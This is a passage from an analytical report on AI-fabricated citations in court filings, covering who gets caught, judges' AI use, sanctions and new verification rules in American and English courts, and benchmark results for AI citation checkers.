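| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

So 90% were solo practices or small firms. Whether that is more than chance would give depends on how many lawyers work in such firms. Pfefferkorn gives no national breakdown and notes only that small and solo practices dominate the profession. If *s* is the share of lawyers who work in them, then lawyers in small firms were caught more often than other lawyers by a factor of roughly

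$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{s/(1-s)}$$

If half of all lawyers worked in small firms, the factor would be nine. If three-quarters did, it would be three, and if 90% did, there would be no difference. The best comparison would be with small firms' share of court filings rather than their share of lawyers, because many lawyers never go to court.

Pfefferkorn attributed the errors to the plaintiff's lawyers in 64 cases (56%) and to the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15 were cases, such as bankruptcies, that don't divide neatly into two sides. If both sides were equally likely to be caught, a split at least as uneven as 64 to 35 would happen about 0.5% of the time. But this may not be separate from the finding about firm size, because people who sue companies often hire small firms, while the companies can afford large ones.

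The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and LexisNexis's tools in three. ChatGPT may have appeared most often because more lawyers used it, so these counts don't show that it is the least reliable. They also depend on the lawyers' accounts, which can be wrong. Laci Hamilton, for example, blamed Westlaw for citations that had come in a colleague's email.

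The sample is small, and five lawyers were involved in more than one case, including one who was involved in four within 30 days. Pfefferkorn plausibly suggests that overworked lawyers in small offices find AI especially tempting, but she had no data on their workloads.

### People without lawyers

Most of the known cases involve self-represented litigants, people who argue a case without a lawyer. Pfefferkorn left them out of her analysis, but the data she downloaded included 160 American cases involving them, 58% of the combined total. They also filed the material in 30 of the 50 decisions from May 2026.

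The pattern is similar in Britain. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving self-represented litigants and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures don't establish which group makes more errors.

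Self-represented people seem to be overrepresented. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term average of 11%. The comparison is rough because Charlotin also covers state courts, where self-representation is more common.

Self-represented litigants who cite fake cases may also be easier to catch. A self-represented plaintiff usually faces a lawyer who can look up every citation in a commercial database. When a lawyer cites a fake case against a self-represented opponent, it may go unchecked unless the judge looks it up.

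### Judges who use AI

A case enters the database only if a judge learns of the error and writes about it. One federal judge, who has 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, admitted that they probably wouldn't discover fakes in lawyers' briefs "unless opposing counsel spots those". Other judges have their clerks run AI checks on briefs. The chance that a fake citation is found therefore depends partly on which judge gets the case.

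These comments come from a survey of federal judges that also asked about their own use of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. Of those who answered, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22% did so weekly or daily.

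The judges used Westlaw's AI research tools most (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%). The most common purpose was legal research (30%). Only two judges used AI to draft documents for the court file, such as orders and opinions, and two used it to make decisions.

The 62% figure depends on the wording of the question, which listed tools by name. When a later question asked what judges used AI for, 51% answered that they didn't use it in their work, including 15 judges who had just reported using a tool. Most of those 15 used one monthly or rarely and may not have thought that counted.

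A third of the judges permitted AI use in their chambers, and some of them encouraged it. Another 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24% had no official policy. These categories overlap considerably. One judge who prohibited AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and one who encouraged it did not allow it to write orders or opinions. Several judges did not know whether their staff used AI, so the survey probably understates use in chambers. Wingate's and Neals's flawed rulings both began with staff.

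Random selection doesn't protect the survey from non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 9 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. The true share of users would be about 45% if judges who use AI were twice as likely to answer as those who don't, and about 76% if they were half as likely. Users may have been more willing to answer because they enjoy questions about AI, or less willing because the survey went out only about six weeks after Wingate and Neals had to explain their errors to a senator. Appeals judges are barely represented, since only six replied.

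The survey is good evidence that AI use is common among federal judges, but it can't establish exactly what share of them use it. It also leaves out state judges, who make up most of the judges in the United States.

### The missing denominator

We can't calculate an error rate from the number of cases, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. People seldom disclose AI use, and it is hard to detect.

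Shah and Levy ran AI-detection software on a random sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. They estimated that the share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026) used a different detection method on complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and similar cases. Among complaints written since generative AI became widespread, excluding those on standard forms, it classified 13.9% as AI-drafted. These were more likely than the others to be dismissed.

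Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for their detector did not include legal text, and that such tools often flag human writing by mistake. Shah and Levy's data partly address this. Their detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI chatbots, so it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI. That check does not measure how much AI writing the detector misses.

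According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026), one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on how the researchers set it. They then calibrated their detectors with filings they could be fairly sure involved AI, taken from Charlotin's database. By their conservative estimate, more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022.

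Shah and Levy's data cover about 4.5 million cases over 21 years, or more than 200,000 a year. If 18% of the complaints contained AI text, that would be nearly 40,000 complaints a year in the federal courts alone. Charlotin had found about 1,400 cases from 2026 worldwide, which fits his view that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". But dividing one number by the other would not give a real error rate, because complaints mostly set out facts and fake citations tend to appear in legal arguments.

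The count of cases also misses many errors, because no court decision mentions them. The parties may settle before anyone looks up the citation, or a lawyer may quietly withdraw a brief after a call from the other side. A judge may also reject an argument on other grounds without mentioning that it cites a fake case.

Misreadings of real cases are the AI errors that courts are most likely to miss. Charlotin recorded a misrepresented authority in 28 of the 50 recent decisions from May 2026. Only one of those involved misrepresentation alone. In the other 27, the filing also contained something invented, such as a case or a quotation. An invented case probably prompts the court to read the other cited cases closely. A misread case by itself looks like an ordinary lawyer's mistake, so even a judge who notices it has little reason to suspect AI.

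### Why the count can rise while errors become rarer

The number of cases in the database is roughly

$$N = A \times e \times d$$

where *A* is the number of filings written with AI, *e* is the share of those with a hallucinated citation, and *d* is the share of those errors that end up in the database. The numbers in this table are invented. Each of the three later years has nine times as many cases as the earlier one.

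| | AI-assisted filings (*A*) | Share with an error (*e*) | Share recorded (*d*) | Cases (*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Later year, errors rarer | 180,000 | 5% | 10% | 900 |
| Later year, errors as common | 90,000 | 10% | 10% | 900 |
| Later year, errors more common | 90,000 | 20% | 5% | 900 |

AI use has certainly grown, rising 18-fold in Shah and Levy's sample of complaints. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opponents knew what to look for after *Mata*, and Charlotin has been collecting the cases since April 2025. More use and better detection could together explain the growth in cases found up to early 2026, even if each AI-assisted filing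 became less likely to contain an invented case. It is uncertain whether that happened, because Liu and colleagues found no consistent fall in the rate of false citations across ChatGPT models.

The fall in late 2026 is just as ambiguous. Charlotin attributes it to a drop in *e*, which is likely for invented cases because models have improved. But *d* may have dropped too, because judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem and errors may have shifted towards misread cases that nobody traces to AI. Charlotin also told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

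An audit could separate these explanations. Researchers would pick court filings at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and look up every source the filings cite. Doing the same with briefs filed before ChatGPT's release would show how many of the errors are new.

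## Sanctions and professional rules

American courts could punish lawyers for false citations long before chatbots existed, and most of the penalties since *Mata* rest on those older powers. Since 2024, courts and professional bodies have added guidance and signing rules written with AI in mind. It is hard to tell whether the penalties or the newer measures have made lawyers check their citations more.

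### Duties older than AI

Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a court paper, and the procedure for sanctions depends on whether an opponent or the judge starts it. An opponent must serve the sanctions motion on the lawyer and wait 21 days before filing it, so the lawyer has time to withdraw the paper without penalty. A judge acting without a motion doesn't have to wait, but must issue an order to show cause, which describes the conduct and requires the lawyer to explain why it didn't break the rule. The penalty can't exceed what is needed to deter the lawyer and others in the same position. In the Second Circuit, a judge acting without a motion must also find bad faith, which helps explain why Castel wrote so much in *Mata* about what the two lawyers knew and when.

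Lawyers also owe courts a duty of candor. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts a version of them. Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to *knowingly* make a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any important false statement they have made. A lawyer who unknowingly cites an invented case in a filing hasn't necessarily broken this rule, but probably breaks it by keeping quiet after finding out.

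Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners to make reasonable efforts to see that their firm's lawyers follow the rules, and require lawyers to supervise paralegals and other assistants. A managing partner can therefore be at fault for a brief even if she never saw it.

### The steps to a penalty in *Noland*

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were invented. Before the hearing, the court ordered the lawyer to show cause why it should not sanction him, and warned that he might have to pay his opponents' fees as well as a penalty to the court.

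He admitted in writing that AI had produced the quotations and asked to correct the briefs instead of paying. At the hearing, he said he had written the first drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and run the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He had not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

The judges held that lawyers have to read the authorities they cite, and quoted another court's view that lawyers "cannot delegate that role to AI". The lawyer also argued that his legal points were sound because real cases he had not cited supported them, but the judges replied that finding those cases was his job.

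To set the amount, the court looked at earlier penalties for frivolous appeals, which a 2013 opinion had put at $6,000 to $12,500. Costs had risen since then, but the lawyer had expressed remorse and said the errors were unintentional, so the court chose what it called a "conservative" $10,000. It also required him to give his client a copy of its opinion and sent one to the State Bar, which can discipline lawyers.

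The court awarded his opponents nothing towards their legal fees because they had neither reported the fake citations nor filed evidence of what those fees were. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) law blog raised the question of what happens to a lawyer who fails to detect an opponent's fake citations, and Cognetryx, an AI vendor, asserts that courts have started faulting lawyers for this. The *Noland* judges, however, withheld fees without announcing a duty to check the other side's citations, and they had "no doubt" that fee awards would be appropriate in some other cases.

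Two months later, another panel of the California Court of Appeal (2025) cited *Noland* and followed the same steps. It ordered a lawyer to explain his fabricated authorities, read his written response, heard him in person, and found that he had not given a good reason to avoid sanctions.

### England after *Ayinde*

English judges rely more on professional regulators. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two unrelated cases together. In one, a junior barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, in which 18 of the 45 citations were to nonexistent cases.

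The barrister denied using AI to write the document. The judges concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would have justified contempt of court proceedings, which can lead to prison, but the judges chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior and may not have been properly supervised. They referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. An earlier judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

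The money was small by American standards, but the court also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against misuse of AI. It warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

In November 2026, *The Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. According to the report, as quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search, and two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The warning in *Ayinde* therefore did not prevent every later error by a lawyer, though we can't tell from one incident whether it prevented others.

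### What makes a penalty heavier

Judges often react more strongly to a cover-up than to the original mistake. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit against the city. The city pointed them out about two weeks later. The judge gave her until September 2025 to supply copies or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a contempt hearing, she offered three other decisions that had slightly different names or came from different years or courts than the ones she had cited. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked her directly.

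The judge fined her $7,500 and found that she had also misrepresented seven real cases. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. On November 24, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, including a neglected roofing dispute that ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. Her suspension is therefore poor evidence of how Ohio would discipline a lawyer for fake citations alone.

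Her $7,500 fine was also smaller than the $10,000 fine in *Noland*, where the lawyer had confessed. Courts weigh different factors, and the judges in *Noland* were partly charging for the time an appeal takes. Judges' stated reasons are therefore a better guide than the amounts to how admitting fault affects a sanction. *Noland* gives remorse as a reason for a lower fine, and Castel wrote in *Mata* that an early admission would have made a difference.

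Lawyers who deny using AI can face professional discipline if judges don't believe them. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, a 2026 NPR report, describes an Omaha lawyer who told Nebraska's supreme court that he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. He denied using AI. The justices referred him for discipline.

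A lawyer who repeatedly files false citations can be removed from a case. A federal judge in Massachusetts found fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings by one lawyer, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

The largest known American penalty came from a federal court in Oregon in spring 2026. Michigan Public puts it at $109,700 and mentions one lawyer. In *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, Alexandra Smyth (2026), the general counsel of LexisNexis, rounds the sum to $110,000 and says two lawyers had submitted 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations. The total covers costs as well as sanctions, so it is not directly comparable with the fine in *Noland*, where the court awarded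 no legal fees.

### Who pays for the mistake

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. Smyth reports that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal in a trust dispute because their lawyer had cited nonexistent cases. It also barred the lawyer from filing there again unless another lawyer co-signs. Smyth's company sells legal AI tools that compete with general chatbots, so she has a commercial interest in stories like this one.

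The judges in *Noland* thought the false citations would have justified dismissing that appeal too. The client lost, but they decided her appeal on its merits because nothing suggested that she knew about the fakes, and because the other side had already answered her arguments. That seems fairer than dismissal, since she had no practical way to check her lawyer's citations.

Courts also differ over how to divide the blame among lawyers. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, by contrast, the judge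 removed the local lawyers from the case along with the lawyers who had used AI.

Hiring someone else to do the research is no defence. In *Deghani v. Castro*, an immigration case in New Mexico, a lawyer said a freelance attorney had given him a brief with several hallucinated cases, and that he had not checked them. The court referred the hiring lawyer to the state bar, according to Thomson Reuters. This follows from *Pavelic*, but it means the person who did the research faces few consequences. The approach in *Ayinde* is better because English courts can refer the drafter, the solicitor and questions about their supervisors to regulators at the same time.

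### New rules and their status

| Measure | What it asks of lawyers or filers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Understand an AI tool's limits and check its output as far as the task requires | Published in 2024; advisory |
| Disclosure orders | State whether AI helped to write a filing | In force in some courts; barred in Florida's state courts |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Represent that cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since June 15, 2026 |
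| Texas Rule 13 | Represent that the signer has verified the filing | Proposed in June 2026; still a proposal in October, by Demir's account |
| California conduct rules | Verify authorities before citing them | Proposed; not adopted by October 2026 |
| Connecticut court rule | Verify citations and evidence that AI produced | Issued |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation | Announced in November 2026; enforceable from the start of 2027 |

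Formal Opinion 512 explains how existing duties such as competence, candor and supervision apply to AI. No court has to follow it, though judges and state bars can use it when they interpret their own rules.

Under *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a chance to respond, a court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

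Florida's older requirement of "good grounds" applies only to the best of the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief". The new sentence has no such limit, so a signer who checked carefully and still cited a fake case has made a false representation, though a judge doesn't have to punish it. The signature now works more like a guarantee that the cited cases exist, whereas Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry.

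It is less clear whether a real case cited for something it doesn't say is "accurately cited". The Texas Supreme Court's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is more explicit. Signers would represent that they had verified the filing, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". A comment adds that the rule is not for disputes about how to interpret real authorities. Lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a case held, and without that limit they could accuse each other of fabrication.

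The Texas proposal would also close a gap in the existing rule, which a groundless filing breaks only if the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. A lawyer who carelessly trusted a chatbot could argue that they did neither. The new representation about accuracy doesn't depend on motive. Judges would have to try lighter penalties before dismissing a case, or explain why those would not work. The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, but Demir still described it as a proposal that month.

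California's proposed changes began with a letter from its supreme court in August 2025. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the candor rule, requiring lawyers to make sure no authority they cite to a court is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. Another comment would require them to verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties. This matters because much legal advice never reaches a courtroom, where an opponent might check it. The proposals would also require managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies for their firms. The second round of public comment closed on August 6.

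Some specialists think AI-specific rules are unnecessary. Pera, an ethics lawyer, told the ABA Journal that the consensus among colleagues is that the existing rules "are just fine". This reading of the law is hard to fault, since the courts in *Noland* and *Park v. Kim* both found a duty to read cited cases without relying on any AI rule. But self-represented litigants file most of the known fakes, and they are unlikely to have read either decision. Courts could at least require them to sign a plain sentence stating what to check.

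### Disclosure or verification

A disclosure rule requires filers to tell the court that they used AI, while a verification rule requires them to check their citations whatever tool they used. Some courts have combined the two.

The best argument for disclosing AI use is that it could show busy judges which briefs to double-check, but this works only while AI use is uncommon. If 900 of 1,000 briefs carry a label, a clerk who trusts the labels can skip only 100. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, told NPR that labelling rules would soon be "swamped as useless", because AI is becoming part of nearly all the software lawyers use.

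Honest filers may also misstate whether they used AI. Survey answers suggested that some federal judges are unsure what counts as using it, and if so, lawyers who rely on an editing program or a search engine's AI summary will be unsure too. The lawyers most likely to file fake citations may be the least likely to disclose AI use, and a disclosure rule does not cover a lawyer like LoDuca, who relied on a colleague.

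Florida chose verification for a more practical reason. Several of its judicial circuits had adopted their own disclosure and certification orders, which the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) called reasonable but a "patchwork". The Supreme Court's order bars local courts from imposing such requirements, but they may still educate filers about AI and warn them about sanctions.

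Connecticut requires lawyers and self-represented filers to independently verify citations and evidence that generative AI produced, and those who ignore the rule risk losing the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Filers need not label AI-generated material, but a judge may still have to decide whether AI produced a citation. The new Tenth Circuit rule, which requires a certificate that a person has verified all authorities and quotations, may raise the same problem, because Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes it as a rule for filings that use AI.

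Verification rules are better on the whole, because they target lawyers' failure to check their filings and judges can enforce them without investigating anyone's software. But lawyers already sign Rule 11 certifications by rote, as Richmond complained, and could do the same with a new one. Disclosure rules, unlike verification rules, would help researchers estimate how many filings involve AI, even if the labels were incomplete. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether any of these rules work.

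### Do sanctions deter?

Cao thinks sanctions have worked and writes that lawyers "now check AI-generated briefs before filing" because skipping the check is worse for them than doing it. As evidence, Cao notes that in 2023 one court sanctioned lawyers over fabricated citations and another ordered lawyers to certify their AI use. These examples show that courts impose penalties and requirements, but they don't show how many lawyers check.

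Others are less convinced. Demir wrote in October 2026 that the number of cases was still growing despite new rules and sanctions, and Pfefferkorn notes that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. Penalties have not stopped false citations, but they may still have reduced them, because increases in AI use and detection could raise the number of known cases even if lawyers were checking more carefully. Suppose lawyers used to catch half of the false citations in their AI drafts and now catch 80%, so the share that gets through has fallen from 50% to 20%. If AI use rose 18-fold over the same period, as it did in Shah and Levy's sample of complaints, filings would still contain about seven times as many false citations.

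Under the cost model, penalties could lead some lawyers to check their citations. If a check costs $50 and a fake has a one-in-five chance of being caught, a $5,000 loss makes checking worthwhile only when at least 5% of citations are wrong. A $110,000 loss makes it worthwhile at 0.23%, which is below the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured. But a penalty that large is exceptional, and it has no effect on a lawyer who believes the tool never invents cases. Self-represented litigants have no law licence to lose, though they can still lose money or their case.

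The fall in cases during 2026 doesn't settle whether sanctions work. Henderson reports that Charlotin credits both better models and greater awareness of hallucinations. That awareness may come from news about sanctions, in which case punishing one lawyer also informs many others. That would be a benefit, but publicity without a large fine might do the same.

Researchers could use Florida's new rule to test the effect of verification rules. They could draw random samples of lawyers' briefs from before and after June 15, 2026, in Florida and in a state whose rules did not change, and look up every citation. Improvements in AI models would affect both states, so a difference-in-differences comparison like the one in the Irish trial would remove most of their influence. Researchers would have to analyse the Florida circuits that already had local orders separately, since the rule changed less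 there.

If the share of briefs with a fabricated citation fell from 2% to 1% in Florida and stayed at 2% elsewhere, researchers would need to check about 5,400 briefs from each state in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use the same method to measure the effect of large penalties by comparing Oregon with a neighbouring state before and after spring 2026. But lawyers everywhere could read about the Oregon case, so that comparison would probably understate the effect.

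## Citation checks, training and tools that lead back to the source

Courts tell lawyers to verify their citations, but lawyers also need to know what a full check involves and how much of it they can leave to software. AI checkers now catch most citations to nonexistent cases. They are worse at detecting when a real case doesn't support the argument, and they flag many correct citations as errors.

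### Checking one citation

A brief in *McCarthy v. Fuller* asked an appeals court to hear an appeal before the trial court had finished with the case. It argued that this would not "swallow the final judgment rule" or impose significant "institutional costs", citing "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for both phrases. A full check of that citation has five steps.

1. **Does the case exist?** The checker looks up the volume and page in a database. Page 608 is in the middle of the case, so a search for it may find nothing. The full citation is *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, 130 S. Ct. 599 (2009).
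2. **Do the name and reference match?** A case called *Mohawk Industries* should start on page 599 of that volume, and the court and year should be right too.
3. **Is the quotation exact?** The checker searches the judgment for the quoted words, allowing for any brackets or gaps that the writer has marked.
4. **Does the page support the claim?** The checker reads pages 608 and 609, and enough of the rest to know who is speaking and what the court decided. In *Mohawk* the U.S. Supreme Court was cautious about allowing more early appeals. The case therefore supports the brief's description of the danger, but the lawyers still have to show that their own appeal doesn't pose it.
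5. **Is the case still good law?** The checker looks for later decisions that overrule or limit it. Paid databases have citators, which list those decisions and flag the damaging ones.

Liu and colleagues gave this passage to an AI agent built on GPT-5. Its search for page 608 failed, so it tried page 599 and found the case, with both phrases in the text. But the free copy of the judgment had no page numbers. Near the end of its 30-step limit, the agent searched the web and found documents that quote *Mohawk* with page numbers. One of them seems to put the first phrase on page 605, outside the range the brief cited. The agent left the page number unconfirmed and did not flag it.

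Software is good at the first two steps because they are look-ups. The third needs only an ordinary text search, once the checker has the text. The fourth is the hardest to automate because it requires legal reading. A citator does much of the fifth, but it can fail to flag a case that is still valid but describes a rule another court has since overruled, as *Reynolds* described the rule in *Casey*.

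None of the five steps reveals a case the writer should have cited but didn't. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) comes closer to testing for that. In one of its tasks, a model gets a legal question and some of the cases a court cited in answering it, and has to name the others. A model can lose points for suggesting a good case the court didn't cite, so the score is only a rough measure of whether the research was complete.

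### New review rules in two judges' chambers

After their flawed rulings in 2025, Judges Wingate and Neals each described new safeguards to the federal courts' administrative office. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must independently review every draft before it goes to the judge. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting, and added to his existing layers of review. Both chambers use a citation-checking tool that contains AI, and both judges say their clerks check its results.

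Printing the cases is a good rule because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. It would have exposed *Cousins*, the invented decision that remained after Wingate's correction. But a clerk can print a judgment without reading it. The Texas lawyer's version of the rule is better because staff must also highlight the relevant passage in each printout, so someone has to find it.

Checking the printed cases would not have caught most of the mistakes in Wingate's first order, because few of the mistakes involved precedents. To find the rest, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the complaint, the statute and the evidence, which would be easier if those documents were attached too.

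A stricter review also doesn't help if a draft can still skip it, as both flawed drafts did. Neither letter describes a safeguard at filing, such as barring staff from docketing an order until a named reviewer has approved it. A written ban has limits too. According to Neals, the intern who used ChatGPT broke both the judge's policy and the law school's strict one.

National guidance is looser. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff on July 31, 2025, eight days after Wingate replaced his order and Neals withdrew his opinion. It warns users not to delegate decisions to AI and recommends that they independently verify everything AI produces, but it leaves the method of checking to each court.

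### How many errors an AI checker finds

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts to test AI systems as checkers. A thousand were excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The researchers kept 390 texts for the final test.

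Their agent can look up citations in CourtListener, open and search judgments, and search the web. After each action it updates a list of the citations, quotations and holdings in the text, marking each one as correct, false or undecided. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors as an agent with these tools and 58.2% without them.

The 84.4% is the agent's *recall*, the share of real errors that it flagged. *Precision* is the share of its flags that were real errors. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%, and its precision follows from the other two figures:

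$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\text{so}\quad P=\frac{F_1 R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times 0.844}{1.688-0.550}\approx 0.41$$

In the researchers' own table, 40.8% of flags pointed to real errors and the rest were false alarms. They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That setup missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
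|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Recall, nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, wrong name or number | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Claude Code has the better F1 score, but it isn't the better checker for every purpose. In a set of texts with 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. GPT-5 raises roughly five extra false alarms for each extra error it finds. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, that is less than an hour's work per extra error, which is worth it for an invented quotation but probably not for a wrong page number.

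In a real brief, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. About a quarter of the citations in the test set contained an error, far more than in most briefs, and false alarms come from the correct ones. In the test, GPT-5 raised about 40 false alarms per 100 correct citations and Claude Code about six. At those rates, a brief with 28 correct citations and two invented cases would get about 11 false alarms from GPT-5 and two from Claude Code. These estimates are rough because a checker can flag several parts of the same citation. A lawyer who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next flag without checking it.

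The planted errors also differ from real ones. The researchers invented cases by citing law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Those are easier to spot than *Varghese*, which had a plausible number in a real series. The misquotations were harder to spot than wholly invented quotations like those in *Farris*, because the researchers changed only a word or two and kept the meaning.

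The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. GPT-5 still hit its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. But the agent found more than ten small mistakes that lawyers had made without AI, such as "Roadway Express v. Pipe" for "Piper", so a checker can be useful for any brief.

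### Whether the page supports the claim

Missing page numbers partly explain why these agents did badly on wrong pages. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) removed that obstacle by giving models the text of the cited page and the paragraph that cites it. The models only had to determine whether the page supported the claim.

The correct examples came from court opinions and legal briefs. To make incorrect ones, Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated case or another case cited nearby, or changed only the page. The fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases and 74–93% of the nearby ones, though Verma could test the nearby ones only on court opinions. The configurations caught 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

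| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Correct citations flagged, opinions | Correct citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 79.6% | 34.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

GPT-4o, an older model, caught as many wrong pages as the newer models, partly because it rejected so many citations, including a third to a half of the correct ones. GPT-5.4 caught about as many with far fewer false alarms, so models have improved. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely raised a false alarm but missed most of the wrong pages in court opinions.

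When the models missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic as the claim. Lawyers in a hurry can make the same mistake. A page about notice before a dismissal looks relevant to a brief's claim about notice, even if the court said the opposite. When told to check for support on the cited page itself, the models caught more of the wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions, but they also rejected more correct citations.

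Some of these apparent misses may have been right, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample of the citations agreed with the expected answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Citing the wrong page of the right case is also less serious than misrepresenting a holding. But to catch either error, a checker has to distinguish a page that supports the claim from one that is only about the same subject, and these models often couldn't.

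OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and their best models may do better. Williams calls citation checking a defined task with adequate tool support, giving a Westlaw product as an example. That is fair for looking up citations, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Verma tested the legal publishers' own checkers, so their results can't show how well those products check whether a case supports a claim.

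### What a checker can't see without a subscription

American judgments are in the public domain, but no free service holds all of them. The federal courts' own system, PACER, charges by the page. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it doesn't record whether a case is still good law. In the test by Liu and colleagues, about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, the official page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis.

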